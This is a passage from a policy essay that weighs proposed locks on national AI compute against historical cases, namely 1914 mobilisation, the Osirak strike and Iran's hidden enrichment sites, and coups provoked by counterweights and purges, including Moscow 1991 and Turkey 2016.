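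In St Petersburg, ministers and generals pressed for general mobilisation. The agriculture minister warned Sazonov on 30 July that Russia would face "certain catastrophe" if it waited, and the order went out at 6 p.m. Sazonov seems to have believed that even a general mobilisation could stay secret for a while. The next morning, red posters calling up reservists appeared in the streets, and the German ambassador brought one to the foreign ministry, astonishing the officials there.

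Germany began its own preparatory measures at 1 p.m. on 31 July, little more than an hour after it received confirmation that Russia was mobilising. Later that day it gave Russia 12 hours to stop. Russia did not stop, and on 1 August Germany declared war on it, ordered full mobilisation and invaded Luxembourg.

Germany was the only power for which mobilising meant attacking at once. Its route into France depended on the Belgian city of Liège, a railway junction whose bridges and tunnels the army needed intact. Moltke had written before the war that the army could take Liège only by surprise, before the Belgians fortified the ground between the forts, which they would start doing as soon as they mobilised. The plan was therefore an early seizure, in which special units would attack Belgium as soon as Germany mobilised, long before the rest of the army was ready. According to Van Evera, the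 planners kept it so secret that Bethmann did not know about it, and the Kaiser may not have either. The attack took longer than they had hoped, but Liège fell in time for the advance into France.

### Did the timetables cause the war?

The British historian A. J. P. Taylor called the First World War a "war by timetable". Barbara Tuchman's popular history, *The Guns of August*, described rulers who tried to back away from war while military schedules forced them towards it. Schelling and other strategists treated 1914 as a case of preemption.

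According to Van Evera, mobilising first brings an advantage only if the preparations stay secret for some time, the head start improves the balance of forces, and the better balance lets an army conquer or hold more ground. In 1914, by his estimate, a government could gain at most two to four days by mobilising before an opponent who was about to do so. Those days should have mattered little, because machine guns, barbed wire and railways had made defence much stronger than attack. But most European generals believed that attack was stronger, a belief Van Evera calls the cult of the offensive. A Russian general who thought Germany could use a short lead to win the war had good reason to mobilise early, though he could have waited if he had known how hard attacking would be.

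*The Ideology of the Offensive*, by the political scientist Jack Snyder, also published in 1984, traces the offensive plans of France, Germany and Russia to the biases of those who made them. If Snyder is right, better information might not have been enough, since the planners had reasons of their own to prefer attack.

The evidence that governments raced to move first is mixed, and Van Evera concludes only that the war was preemptive "in some modest measure". Russia announced its partial mobilisation openly. France delayed full mobilisation until Germany had issued its ultimatums, so that Germany would look like the aggressor. Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, suggested that Germany could mobilise two or three days after Russia and still finish first, although at other times he wanted to act quickly. Governments that thought every hour would decide the war would not have made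 these choices. The evidence that Germany had preventive motives is stronger, because its leaders repeatedly said that their chances were getting worse.

Later research also complicates the idea that German generals were confident of a quick victory. Stig Förster, whose work Trachtenberg reports, found that Moltke had expected even a war against France alone to be long and exhausting. Some General Staff studies had judged Schlieffen's aim of surrounding and destroying the French army unachievable. This weakens Van Evera's account of why Germany attacked, but not necessarily his account of the fear, since a general who doubts that his own offensive will work can still be afraid of the enemy's.

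Trachtenberg argues that political leaders knew what they were risking and that blaming the timetables excuses them too easily. The Russians tried to hide their preparatory measures, which suggests they knew the danger. Most governments also understood that Germany could not wait while Russia prepared, since the German plan depended on Russia mobilising slowly. Bethmann may not have known about Liège, but he had explained that Germany would have to strike immediately if Russia mobilised.

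Trachtenberg also doubts that there was a working peace process for mobilisation to interrupt. Governments had given little thought to the terms of a settlement and became interested in one only when military preparations had made war likely. He follows Schelling in treating a crisis as a competition in taking risks, in which a dangerous step shows that a government is serious. By this reasoning, Russia's partial mobilisation helped by persuading Bethmann to look for a way out. But it could also convince Germany that Russia would always be hostile and that it was better to fight now. According to Van Evera, Germany apparently decided to attack when it learned of the partial mobilisation, before it knew of the general one. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully, though Trachtenberg accepts that Bethmann was torn between settling and fighting.

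Trachtenberg does accept much of the case against Russia's general mobilisation, which cut short talks that might have succeeded. On 29 July the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told Germany that he could obtain satisfaction for Austria if it accepted mediation. On 31 July he went further and offered to stand aside if France and Russia rejected a reasonable German proposal. But Berlin had probably heard of Russia's general mobilisation before Grey drafted the second offer. The historian Luigi Albertini thought this offer might have worked if Grey had made it six or seven days earlier.

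Historians disagree about which government did most to bring on the war. Christopher Clark argues in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) that the Russian measures of 24 and 25 July made a general war much more likely. Ulrich Trumpener showed in 1976 that German generals knew much about those measures, which makes their demands for action look more like a reaction to Russia. But Russia had reasons to act besides its slow mobilisation. Dominic Lieven stresses the Russian elite's sympathy for fellow Slavs, which made it hard to abandon Serbia, and Sean McMeekin emphasises Russian ambitions at the Turkish Straits.

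Fritz Fischer, the German historian who put most of the blame for the war on his own country, thought Germany would have gone to war even if Russia had not mobilised. Dale Copeland, replying to Trachtenberg, argues that Germany preferred a continental war to an Austrian victory over Serbia alone, so the exact order of the mobilisations is a distraction. Stephen Schuker adds that the threat Germany feared was only hypothetical. Robert Jervis, who introduces the debate, finds the German fears more reasonable than Schuker does.

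If Fischer and Copeland are right, the hurried events of late July explain little about why war came. But Germany's fear of a stronger Russia that could mobilise faster still matters in Copeland's account, because it gave Germany a reason to fight before its position got worse. Russia's slow mobilisation had protected Germany, and German leaders expected to lose that protection within a few years.

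Russia's slow mobilisation clearly explains why it started preparing on 25 July, before Austria had declared war. The earlier lead-time calculation predicts such an early start for a country that needs two weeks to get ready, and fear of a German response explains why Russia prepared in secret. It is less certain how far slow mobilisation explains the war itself. If Russia could have mobilised in a day, it could have put off its preparations for most of that week, and diplomats would have had several more days without alarming reports from the border. Those days would have helped only if Germany was willing to settle, and Copeland and Trachtenberg disagree about whether it was.

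### A delay that nobody imposed

Russia's delay in mobilising came from long distances and limited railways, and nobody had designed it as a safeguard. Russia needed no foreign permission to mobilise, and it could openly shorten the delay in peacetime by building more railways. A government with locked chips would have to cheat or renegotiate to shorten its delay. Building railways, like cheating or renegotiating, might alarm a rival, but it broke no agreement.

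Russia also had no equivalent of a keyholder. If Austria and Germany had suddenly attacked, nobody could have moved Russia's reservists to the frontier overnight, whereas the keyholders of locked compute could approve a genuine emergency request within a day.

Germany's response was dangerous because its plan relied on Russia being slow. Once Russia began to mobilise, German generals believed they could neither wait nor respond on a small scale. An invasion is also hard to undo. Keyholders who refuse a licence, by contrast, can sign a new one if the alarm proves false, so they have less reason to hurry, unless the lock is their only protection.

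Russia's generals opposed the failed attempt at partial mobilisation largely because they thought it would interfere with full mobilisation. A government with locked chips might likewise respond to a modest emergency by trying to unlock all of them if requesting a few would delay access to the rest. Keyholders could reduce this danger by letting the government unlock a small share quickly without delaying its access to more.

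## Iraq and Iran: nuclear constraints, attack and hidden facilities

Keyholders can safely release a small share of a country's chips only if they know where the rest are. A constrained government may secretly build what it wants elsewhere, as Iraq and Iran both did with nuclear technology. Both belonged to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliged them to accept inspections, and both faced bombing or the threat of it. If inspections drive work into hiding, a stricter lock will produce more hidden work, but if attacks are the cause, the lock may be sound and the danger comes from how others respond to suspicion.

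### What France and the inspectors controlled

In the mid-1970s Iraq asked France for a reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. France instead sold it a research reactor known as Osirak. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) collects estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could have produced without interference. Iraq expected about 2 kilograms a year, the French about 4 and the Israelis about 8, and even the most sophisticated bomb needs 5 kilograms.

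But Iraq would have had to make the plutonium under observation. French technicians worked at the site and filed daily reports. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, would have visited every two to four weeks, and cameras would probably have monitored the reactor pool. Producing enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used far more fuel than research did. Bennett Ramberg, in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, adds that France had promised to withhold new fuel if it found evidence of misuse.

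French fuel therefore worked rather like an operating licence. France also tried to introduce something like a baseline ruleset by offering a new fuel, Caramel, that could run the reactor but was useless for a bomb. Iraq refused it, and Caramel was not yet on the market, so in 1980 France shipped about 12 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium under the original contract. This was the weakest point in the arrangement, because only inspectors and seals protected the uranium once it was on Iraqi soil.

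Critics thought Iraq could invent a reason to keep the inspectors out. Iraq did so for a few months in 1980, arguing that the building was unsafe after an Iranian air raid on the complex. But some French technicians stayed, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. Reiter concludes that inspectors and technicians would probably have noticed any serious diversion, and that France would then have cut off supplies.

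Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, was not willing to rely on that. Diplomacy, explosions at a French warehouse that held the reactor core, and the killing of three scientists had all failed to stop the sale. Begin wanted to bomb Osirak before it started up, to avoid spreading radioactive material, so Israel had its own deadline. Richard Wilson, a physicist who inspected the ruins in 1982, later rejected the claim that an attack on a working reactor would have contaminated Baghdad. But Begin believed it, and he went ahead despite the doubts of his deputy prime minister and his head of military intelligence. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the main reactor in under two minutes.

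### A secret programme within three months

Saddam Hussein had wanted nuclear weapons for years, but his government had done little to get them before the attack on the Osirak reactor in June 1981. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) reconstructed the Iraqi programme from new Iraqi sources and interviews with scientists, including Jafar Dhia Jafar, who later ran it. She found that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme. In an article quoted in Media Matters' *WSJ distorts Osirak strike outcome*, she wrote that Iraq had no organisation, staff or budget dedicated to acquiring a bomb before the attack, but had all three by September.

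Jafar was in prison when Israel bombed Osirak. Saddam brought him back that September and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. Jafar persuaded him not to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, arguing, according to Reiter, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." IAEA inspectors could then keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins, which made Iraq look harmless.

| | Before the attack | By 1991 |
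|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Nothing dedicated to weapons | A separate secret organisation |
| Scientists | About 400 | About 7,000 |
| Money | $400 million | $5–10 billion |
| Method | Plutonium from a reactor | Enriched uranium |
| Outsiders' view of the work | French technicians and IAEA inspectors on site | Almost none |

The figures of 400 scientists and $400 million come from Reiter and presumably cover Iraq's nuclear work in general, since Braut-Hegghammer found nobody assigned to weapons. The growth took ten years, and Iraq was at war with Iran for most of that time, so the air raid should not be credited with all of it. But the change in secrecy and organisation came too quickly for the war to be a good explanation.

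According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, Iraq hid its early enrichment research in new buildings at Tuwaitha, the complex where the bombed Osirak reactor had stood. The location unnerved the staff. Inspectors visited Tuwaitha regularly, but they looked only at what Iraq had declared.

Enriching uranium means raising its share of the isotope that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Iraq put most of its effort into enrichment with very large magnets, which went badly. Braut-Hegghammer's *Unclear Physics* (2016) describes Jafar nervously reporting in April 1987 that his team could not meet the deadline it had promised Saddam two years earlier. Iraq later turned to centrifuges, with German help, and had one working by August 1990.

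That month Iraq invaded Kuwait, and before the Gulf War began in January it tried to turn the inspected reactor fuel into a weapon. This was a failed attempt to break a lock, the French supply arrangement of 1980, during a crisis. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992) reports that UN inspectors who arrived after the war found a magnetic enrichment factory that had put Iraq 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. Allied bombers had missed much of the programme because they did not know where it was.

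### Did the bombing buy time?

Defenders of the raid point out that Saddam had no bomb in 1991. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the delay at up to 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, a former US National Security Council official, argued more carefully that the raid only set Iraq back, but by just enough for the Gulf War and the inspections after it to end the programme for good.

The best evidence for this view, which Reiter takes from an analysis by Jeremy Tamsett, is that Iraq had to switch to enriching uranium after it lost Osirak, and spent a decade struggling with the engineering. Enrichment also competed for money with a secret plutonium reactor, which Iraq gave up in 1988. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult route.

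Reiter replies that Osirak was not a quick route to a bomb. Tamsett assumed that it could make 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, three times the Israeli estimate, and France would have stopped supplying fuel once it noticed the plutonium production. Iraq also had not solved several problems of bomb design by 1991, which would have delayed a bomb made from either plutonium or uranium. Reiter argues that the raid led Iraq to replace a small, observed source of plutonium with a larger, unobserved source of uranium.

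Reiter's reply does not fully answer one point in Tamsett's favor. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), a policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, says that Iraq wanted Osirak mainly for the know-how it would need to run a better, uninspected reactor later. If so, Israel destroyed a reactor meant mainly for training, and it is hard to say how fast well-trained engineers would have built the later one. The raid probably delayed that slow plan somewhat, but it also gave Saddam a reason to start a faster one. The State Department's intelligence branch saw this risk early and predicted that Iraq would spend years evading inspectors, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021).

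### The constraint or the attack?

Some evidence suggests that inspections alone were pushing Iraq towards secrecy. Its scientists wanted larger facilities free of outside oversight. According to an Arms Control Association account, before the bombing they had drawn up plans and bought minor items for a heavy-water reactor, better suited to producing plutonium, and had begun to compare ways of enriching uranium. Khidhir Hamza, a physicist who defected, later said that Iraq decided on a small secret reactor because the IAEA's restrictions were too tight. But former colleagues and inspectors have accused Hamza of exaggerating.

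Plans and studies require little commitment, however, and Iraq says its leaders decided to pursue enrichment only after June 1981. Iraqi officials told UN inspectors the same thing, according to Davis and Kay's article in Physics Today. They had an obvious motive to blame Israel, but the claim is believable because it fits the timing of things that are harder to invent, such as Jafar's return to work and the new organisation's budget.

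The secret reactor had more mixed causes. Iraq resumed the project in 1985, after France had declined to rebuild Osirak. France's refusal, a supply constraint, therefore pushed that part of the programme into secrecy, although there would have been nothing to rebuild without the raid.

The Iraqi evidence therefore suggests that the attack was the main cause of large-scale concealment. The constraint gave Iraq a reason to want uninspected facilities, and it might eventually have built them even without the attack. Reiter accepts that successful inspections could have led to this, but thinks the attack made it happen sooner. Under inspection alone, Iraq's programme drifted for years, which is roughly what a lock is meant to achieve.

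### Natanz and Fordow

Iran began hiding enrichment work before anyone had bombed one of its enrichment plants. In the late 1980s it bought centrifuge designs on the black market, and it later tested centrifuges with undeclared uranium. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building a large plant at Natanz, with halls several metres underground. Iran replied that its agreement with the IAEA required it to declare a plant only six months before nuclear material arrived. That was a fair reading of the old rules, but it did not excuse the undeclared tests.

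The constraint, or at least the refusal to supply, seems to have mattered more in Iran than in Iraq. The United States had spent the 1990s persuading Russia and China not to sell Iran enrichment and related technology, so an open programme would have had few suppliers. Iranian officials also knew that Israel had bombed Osirak, and Iraqi aircraft had repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power reactor at Bushehr in the 1980s. Nobody outside the Iranian government can say how much each of these counted.

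The second plant, Fordow, is inside a mountain near the city of Qom, under 80 to 90 metres of rock by most estimates. Iran told the IAEA about it in September 2009, days before the American, French and British leaders revealed it publicly. It had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, against roughly 50,000 planned at Natanz. That was too few to fuel a power station but enough to make material for a bomb, so a hidden facility a small fraction of the size of the declared one could still matter a great deal.

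Iran told the IAEA that it had chosen the site because of growing threats to attack Natanz, and that it wanted enrichment to continue if an attack came. It said it made the decision in 2007, but the IAEA had satellite pictures of construction there from as early as 2002, so the explanation may be incomplete. The plant's depth still fits the explanation well, because a discreet building would have been enough to hide from inspectors, while 80 metres of rock protects against bombs. In 2020, after an explosion wrecked a centrifuge workshop at Natanz, Iran similarly announced that it would build the replacement inside a nearby mountain.

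Iran's late disclosure of Fordow also damaged confidence in its other declarations. The IAEA told Iran that this raised the question of whether there were other undeclared plants. Inspectors cannot answer that question by examining the known plants more closely.

### Striking before a site is out of reach

In late 2011 and early 2012 Ehud Barak, by then Israel's defence minister, warned that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity", in which it would have moved so much of its programme into sites like Fordow that Israeli bombs could no longer stop it. He was concerned that Israel might have to decide whether to attack well before Iran chose to build a weapon.

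A rough calculation shows why such a date matters. Suppose a state would lose 100 if its rival built a bomb, and would lose 30 by attacking. An attack works 80 per cent of the time on an exposed plant and 20 per cent of the time on a buried one. Let w be the chance that the rival will go on to build a bomb.

If the plant will stay exposed and the state would learn in time of a decision to build, it can wait for proof. Its expected loss is then w × (30 + 20), or 50w, compared with 30 + 20w for attacking at once, so waiting is better for any w below 1. But if the plant is about to go underground, a later attack would prevent a loss of only 20 and cause one of 30, so the state would never launch it. The expected loss from waiting is then 100w, and attacking at once is better if w is above 37.5 per cent.

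The state may also suspect that the rival already has a second plant that an attack would not reach. If the probability of that is h, attacking the known plant has only a 0.8(1 − h) chance of preventing the rival from getting a nuclear weapon, and the threshold rises to 0.375/(1 − h).

| What the state expects | Chance of a bomb above which it attacks now |
|---|---|
| The plant will stay exposed | Never attacks without proof |
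| The plant is about to go underground | 37.5% |
| The same, with a 25% chance of a second, hidden plant | 50% |
| The same, with a 50% chance of a second, hidden plant | 75% |

A state has a reason to strike now if it expects a rival to hide its plant soon. Believing that the rival has already hidden one makes a limited air strike look pointless, but the state may then consider an invasion.

Inspectors had dismantled Iraq's nuclear programme in the 1990s, but after Iraq's decade of successful deception, few governments trusted its denials. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003, chiefly on the stated ground that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction. American investigators then found no active nuclear programme. The Bush administration had other motives, and historians still argue about their weight. Debs and Monteiro nevertheless use the war as a main example in arguing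 that fear of unseen weapons work can lead to an attack on a state that is doing none.

Syria built a reactor in secret, with no inspectors, and Israel destroyed it in September 2007 before it started up. Syria did not rebuild. Ramberg takes this to mean that force can end a programme if the country, like Syria but unlike Iraq, lacks the scientists to begin again.

Suspicion of a nuclear programme usually does not lead to an attack. Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief counted only three limited attacks of this kind by 2011, in Norway during the Second World War, in Iraq and in Syria. Despite Barak's warning, Israel did not attack Fordow for more than a decade. One reason was that the United States had a bomb of nearly 14 tonnes, designed for deeply buried targets, which Israel lacked. The United States could therefore wait longer than Israel and still strike effectively. But Israel could safely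 wait only if it trusted a future American president to act, and this is another promise that nobody can make binding.

The other reason was the 2015 agreement, under which Iran stopped enriching uranium at Fordow and allowed frequent inspections. In the calculation, this lowered both w and h. The United States left the agreement in 2018. Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow the next year and later reduced inspectors' access.

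### What inspectors have seen since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its obligations. Iran responded by announcing another enrichment plant in a secure place, which it told the agency was at Isfahan. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) reports that inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing that day. Israel had been preparing for months, so the announcement cannot have prompted the attack. But it shows that Iran had prepared another site before the attack, while under both diplomatic pressure and the threat of war.

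The United States joined in on 22 June, dropping twelve of its largest bombs on Fordow and two on Natanz. Fordow was too deep for Israel's bombs, and only the United States had one big enough to reach it. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known enrichment plants except the new one.

The strikes also cost outsiders most of their knowledge of Iran's nuclear programme. In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network at Isfahan that was among the targets. Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the level needed for a bomb. By the IAEA's standard, that is enough for roughly ten weapons if enriched further. Nobody outside Iran has been able to check what became of the uranium,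 according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026).

A second war, which began on 28 February 2026, hit nuclear sites again. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant that month, which the strikes had not damaged, but they have seen none of the bombed facilities since June 2025. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran justifies the lack of access by citing the safety of its sites and an American offer of rewards for nuclear information, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). Iraq gave a similar excuse in 1980, but French technicians were still on site at the time.

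None of this proves that Iran has a secret weapons programme. Iran has long denied wanting a bomb, and the IAEA says only that it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted material. Braut-Hegghammer predicted in a 2011 brief that bombing a country as advanced as Iran could speed up its pursuit of a weapon, but there is too little public evidence to tell whether she was right. Two of the countries that must decide whether to strike again know less about Iran's uranium than they did before they bombed it, and Iran cannot easily prove that it has no secret programme without revealing targets they could still bomb.

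Keyholders who suspect a hidden stock of chips would face a milder version of this problem. Letting a licence lapse is closer to France withholding fuel than to an air raid, but the keyholders would still lose a great deal if the government responded by expelling the inspectors. An agreement could reduce that risk by requiring that inspectors stay in the data centres while the chips are off, and that the government get its next licence only if the inspectors have been there throughout.

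## Coups launched before the door closed

Army officers who learn that they are about to lose their commands face much the same choice as the president with six months left. Their soldiers will obey them this week but may not next month. Coups, in which people inside a government illegally try to seize executive power, have also happened often enough to study statistically, unlike air raids on nuclear reactors. They are the closest evidence on whether a safeguard against a power grab can trigger one.

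Many rulers protect themselves from their own armies by creating rival armed units outside the army's chain of command, such as presidential guards, militarised police or militias. This is called counterbalancing. No force can then seize the state alone, much as no keyholder can run locked chips alone. A compute lock, however, would protect everyone else from a president, so the president corresponds to the army officers in this comparison, and whoever installs the lock corresponds to the ruler.

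### Rival forces and the year after

*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) tests whether counterbalancing works, using data on security forces across many countries and case studies of 16 coup attempts. De Bruin's 2020 book extends the work with data that cover 110 countries over fifty years and draw on more than 2,200 documents, memoirs and media reports (Duck of Minerva, *6+1 Questions*, 2021). Both the article and the book find that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against a ruler who has counterweights. But counterweights do not deter attempts, and creating a new one raises the risk of an attempt in the following year.

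De Bruin finds that counterweights work more by giving some forces an incentive to resist a coup than by making a plot harder to organise, though commanders of separate forces do rarely meet. Members of a presidential guard can expect a new regime to demote or disband them, so some of them fight. This suggests choosing keyholders by what they would lose in a seizure. An auditor that would lose its role has a strong reason to refuse to sign, while a chip manufacturer might expect to keep selling to whoever won.

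Counterbalancing can still make a ruler safer even if it provokes coup attempts. Nearly half of all coup attempts succeed, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of De Bruin's book. If a counterweight cut that share to a third, attempts could rise by about 50 per cent without making successful coups more common. But the extra attempts come early, when a new force may be half trained and least able to resist. The ruler therefore probably runs the greatest risk at the start and gets most of the protection later.

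The danger also depends on the type of force. The table sets De Bruin's statistical results beside four cases she compares in detail.

| New force | Risk of a coup attempt in the following year | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Popular militia | Higher | Mali, where the army overthrew Modibo Keita in 1968 |
| Intelligence service | Higher | None of the four |
| Presidential guard | No significant change | Ghana, where the army overthrew Kwame Nkrumah in 1966 |
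| Militarised police | No significant change | Sierra Leone and Cuba, where the rulers survived |

In Ghana, the guard seems to have provoked the army, even though guards in general show no clear effect. The officers who removed Nkrumah complained afterwards that his guard had better equipment than they did.

That complaint is about status, and De Bruin thinks such resentment is what provokes new attempts. Unlike the motive for early seizure, which ends once the militia is ready, resentment of its weapons and pay may last for years. A rise in attempts within a year fits either motive. But if officers were mainly trying to beat a deadline, new presidential guards ought to be among the most provocative forces, because they stand between the army and the palace. The lack of a clear effect for guards therefore counts somewhat in favour of resentment.

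This difference matters for locks because a president who had no chance to act before a lock took effect could still find it humiliating to ask two foreign governments for permission to use the country's own data centres.

Counterweights can also make coups more violent. De Bruin finds that coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but that the risk is higher where an armed counterweight exists. She contrasts a bloodless coup in the Dominican Republic in 1963 with one in 1965 that grew into a civil war. Keyholders with only cryptographic keys cannot shoot back, so a lock by itself should not carry this danger. But a government that posted a separate armed force at its data centres to protect the lock would create an ordinary counterweight, with the same risks.

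Another explanation for De Bruin's result is that rulers created counterweights because they already faced a threat, and the counterweights did not cause the extra attempts. A ruler who hears rumours of a plot may create a militia in response, and the plotters may then attempt the coup they had already planned. The Strategy Bridge notes that De Bruin says she cannot show her own explanation to be better than this one. Data on compute locks would have the same flaw, since a parliament would be most eager to lock the chips of a president it already distrusted.

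### Purging when it is safe

This problem would be serious if rulers mostly took such precautions when a coup was likely. But *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth, 2016) finds that purges, in which a dictator dismisses or demotes officers who might threaten him, are more common when the risk of a coup is temporarily low.

Her explanation starts from the fact that a purge takes time to work. Dismissed officers keep their friends and influence for a while, and during that time they can still stage a coup. Let p₁ be the officers' chance of success today, p₂ their chance later if the dictator leaves them alone, and c the severity of the purge, which cuts the later chance to p₂/(1 + c). In Sudduth's model the officers tolerate the purge as long as

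p₂/(1 + c) ≥ p₁.

The harshest purge they will accept is therefore c = p₂/p₁ − 1, which leaves them as strong later as they are now. If they have a 20 per cent chance of success today and would have 40 per cent next year, the dictator can cut that later chance in half without provoking them. If they have 50 per cent today and would have 40 per cent next year, they strike at once even without a purge.

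Sudduth argues that officers are unusually weak just after a successful coup, because everybody has seen that enough armed men support the new dictator and few would join a plot against him. She tested this on 438 leaders of 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003, using news reports to identify purges, which occurred in 320 of about 3,200 leader-years. Dictators who had come to power in a coup faced a lower risk of being overthrown in another for roughly their first three years, and for about five years they were more likely to purge than other dictators. Those who had come to power by other means were most exposed to coups at the beginning and purged least then.

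Sudduth leaves out officers who fought against the new dictator during the coup, since purging them might simply be punishment. The pattern also holds when she excludes people close to the previous government. She then looks at changes within each country, and finds that purges are more likely, and reach higher ranks, when the risk of a coup falls below the country's usual level. This test is less independent than it seems, because its measure of risk comes from her own model of coups, which already includes how the dictator took power and how long ago.

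Sudduth's *Coup risk, coup-proofing strategy and leader survival* (2017) reaches the same conclusion about precautions against coups in general. Leaders take fewer precautions as the risk of a coup rises, because the army can deter them by threatening one. If rulers also create counterweights mainly in years when the risk of a coup is low, De Bruin's comparison would tend to understate how much counterweights provoke coups, which would make her finding harder to dismiss.

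Some doubt remains, because *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (Kyzym, 2025) finds that failed coups also lead dictators to add counterweights, although the effect is moderate. A failed coup weakens the plotters who took part and may scare off others, so its aftermath could be a safe time for the ruler to act. But the attempt also shows that the country has officers willing to try, and some of them may still be in their posts.

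Rulers can also misjudge their timing. In October 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad, presumably to make it harder for him to respond. Officers refused to obey Musharraf's successor, and within 17 hours they had arrested both the successor and Sharif. Sudduth mentions similar responses to moves against army commanders in Uganda in 1971 and Guinea-Bissau in 1998. The dangerous period can be short. In Pakistan, the coup came after Musharraf had formally lost his post but before the new chief had taken control of the army.

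### When to install a lock

Sudduth's condition means that a president has no reason to rush to seize power before a compute lock if the lock will leave him no weaker than he is today. This condition may be easier to meet with AI than with armies, because chips that could replace only a few disloyal officials now might replace many in three years. An early lock could therefore limit power that the president does not yet have.

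Suppose that controlling the chips would give a seizure a 20 per cent chance of success today and a 50 per cent chance in three years. A lock installed now that keeps the chance at 20 per cent would not reduce what the president could already do. If the same lock were installed in three years, it would cut his chance from 50 to 20 per cent, so he would have a reason to act before it arrived. With the payoffs from the earlier window calculation, a president whose chance today was below 37.5 per cent would not seize the chips early, however strict the coming lock was, because the risk of failure would outweigh the possible gain.

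This is a fairly strong argument for installing locks before AI systems are good enough to help anyone take power. But locks look least necessary then, and parliaments seldom spend money and offend allies to guard against a danger that few voters have noticed. Within a presidency, the early months should be safer than later ones, because the president has not yet had time to put loyal people in charge of the army and the data centres.

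The model leaves out some things that could make its predicted timing wrong. It assumes that officers know their chances exactly and care only about winning. A real president might overrate his chances, or might fear prison enough to accept poor ones. A president who expected AI to become much more powerful might object to losing that future power, even though he could gain nothing by moving early. He would be more likely to fight the lock in parliament or build hidden capacity than to send soldiers to the data centres.

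### Moscow, August 1991

Annual data can't show whether plotters were trying to beat a particular date. Individual coups can, but they are easy to misread because almost any attempt is soon followed by an event that looks like a deadline. The evidence that plotters were acting to beat a deadline is stronger if they knew in advance that the event would weaken them, and stronger still if they changed their plans because of it.

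The plotters in Moscow clearly wanted to act before 20 August 1991, when the first Soviet republics, including Russia, were due to sign a new Union Treaty. The treaty, which the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, had negotiated that summer, would have moved a great deal of power from the central government to the republics. Gorbachev announced the signing date on television on 2 August, then went on holiday to Crimea. On 18 August a delegation arrived there and demanded that he declare a state of emergency. When he refused, they kept him isolated at his villa. The next morning a committee that included the prime minister, the defence minister and the head of the KGB announced that it had taken charge.

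The plotters therefore had 18 days to act, and they moved with two left. Gorbachev's absence made it easier to isolate him, but he had been away for two weeks, so the holiday alone does not explain why they waited until that weekend. He was about to return for the signing, which would have ended both the chance to isolate him on holiday and the chance to act before the signing.

The signing also threatened the plotters personally. In late July, Gorbachev had talked with Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, and Nursultan Nazarbayev, the leader of Kazakhstan, about replacing officials once the treaty was in force, including Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB, and Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister. Yeltsin later wrote that the KGB had recorded the conversation. If so, Kryuchkov knew that the treaty would lead to his dismissal as well as weaken the state he served.

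There is good evidence that the treaty determined the timing. Anatoly Lukyanov, the chairman of the Soviet parliament, attacked it in a statement that the media carried alongside the committee's first announcements, and several plotters later said they had acted to save the Union. It is harder to tell whether they cared more about the country or their careers, because both were at risk on nearly the same date and a defeated plotter would rather claim to have been saving his country. The courts did not settle the question. Parliament granted the defendants an amnesty in 1994, and the one general who refused it, Valentin Varennikov, was acquitted.

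The KGB had worked on plans for emergency rule since at least the previous winter, and in June the prime minister, Valentin Pavlov, had asked parliament for wider powers. The treaty did not create the wish for emergency rule, but its signing date gave people who were already considering a seizure a reason to stop delaying, as the theory of early seizure predicts.

### Turkey, July 2016

The officers who tried to overthrow Turkey's government on 15 July 2016 seem to have faced two deadlines, one weeks away and another that arrived within hours. Every summer the Supreme Military Council decides which senior officers to promote and which to retire. Many people expected its next meeting, due around the start of August, to remove officers whom the government suspected of following Fethullah Gülen, a Turkish preacher living in the United States. Prosecutors in Izmir were reportedly also preparing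 arrests.

On the afternoon of 15 July an army officer told the national intelligence agency about a plot. The General Staff then banned military flights and ordered tanks to stay in their bases. According to Turkish prosecutors, the plotters had planned to begin at 3 a.m. on 16 July and responded by moving the start up to 8.30 p.m. on 15 July. By about ten o'clock, when people were still awake, soldiers were blocking the Bosphorus bridges in Istanbul.

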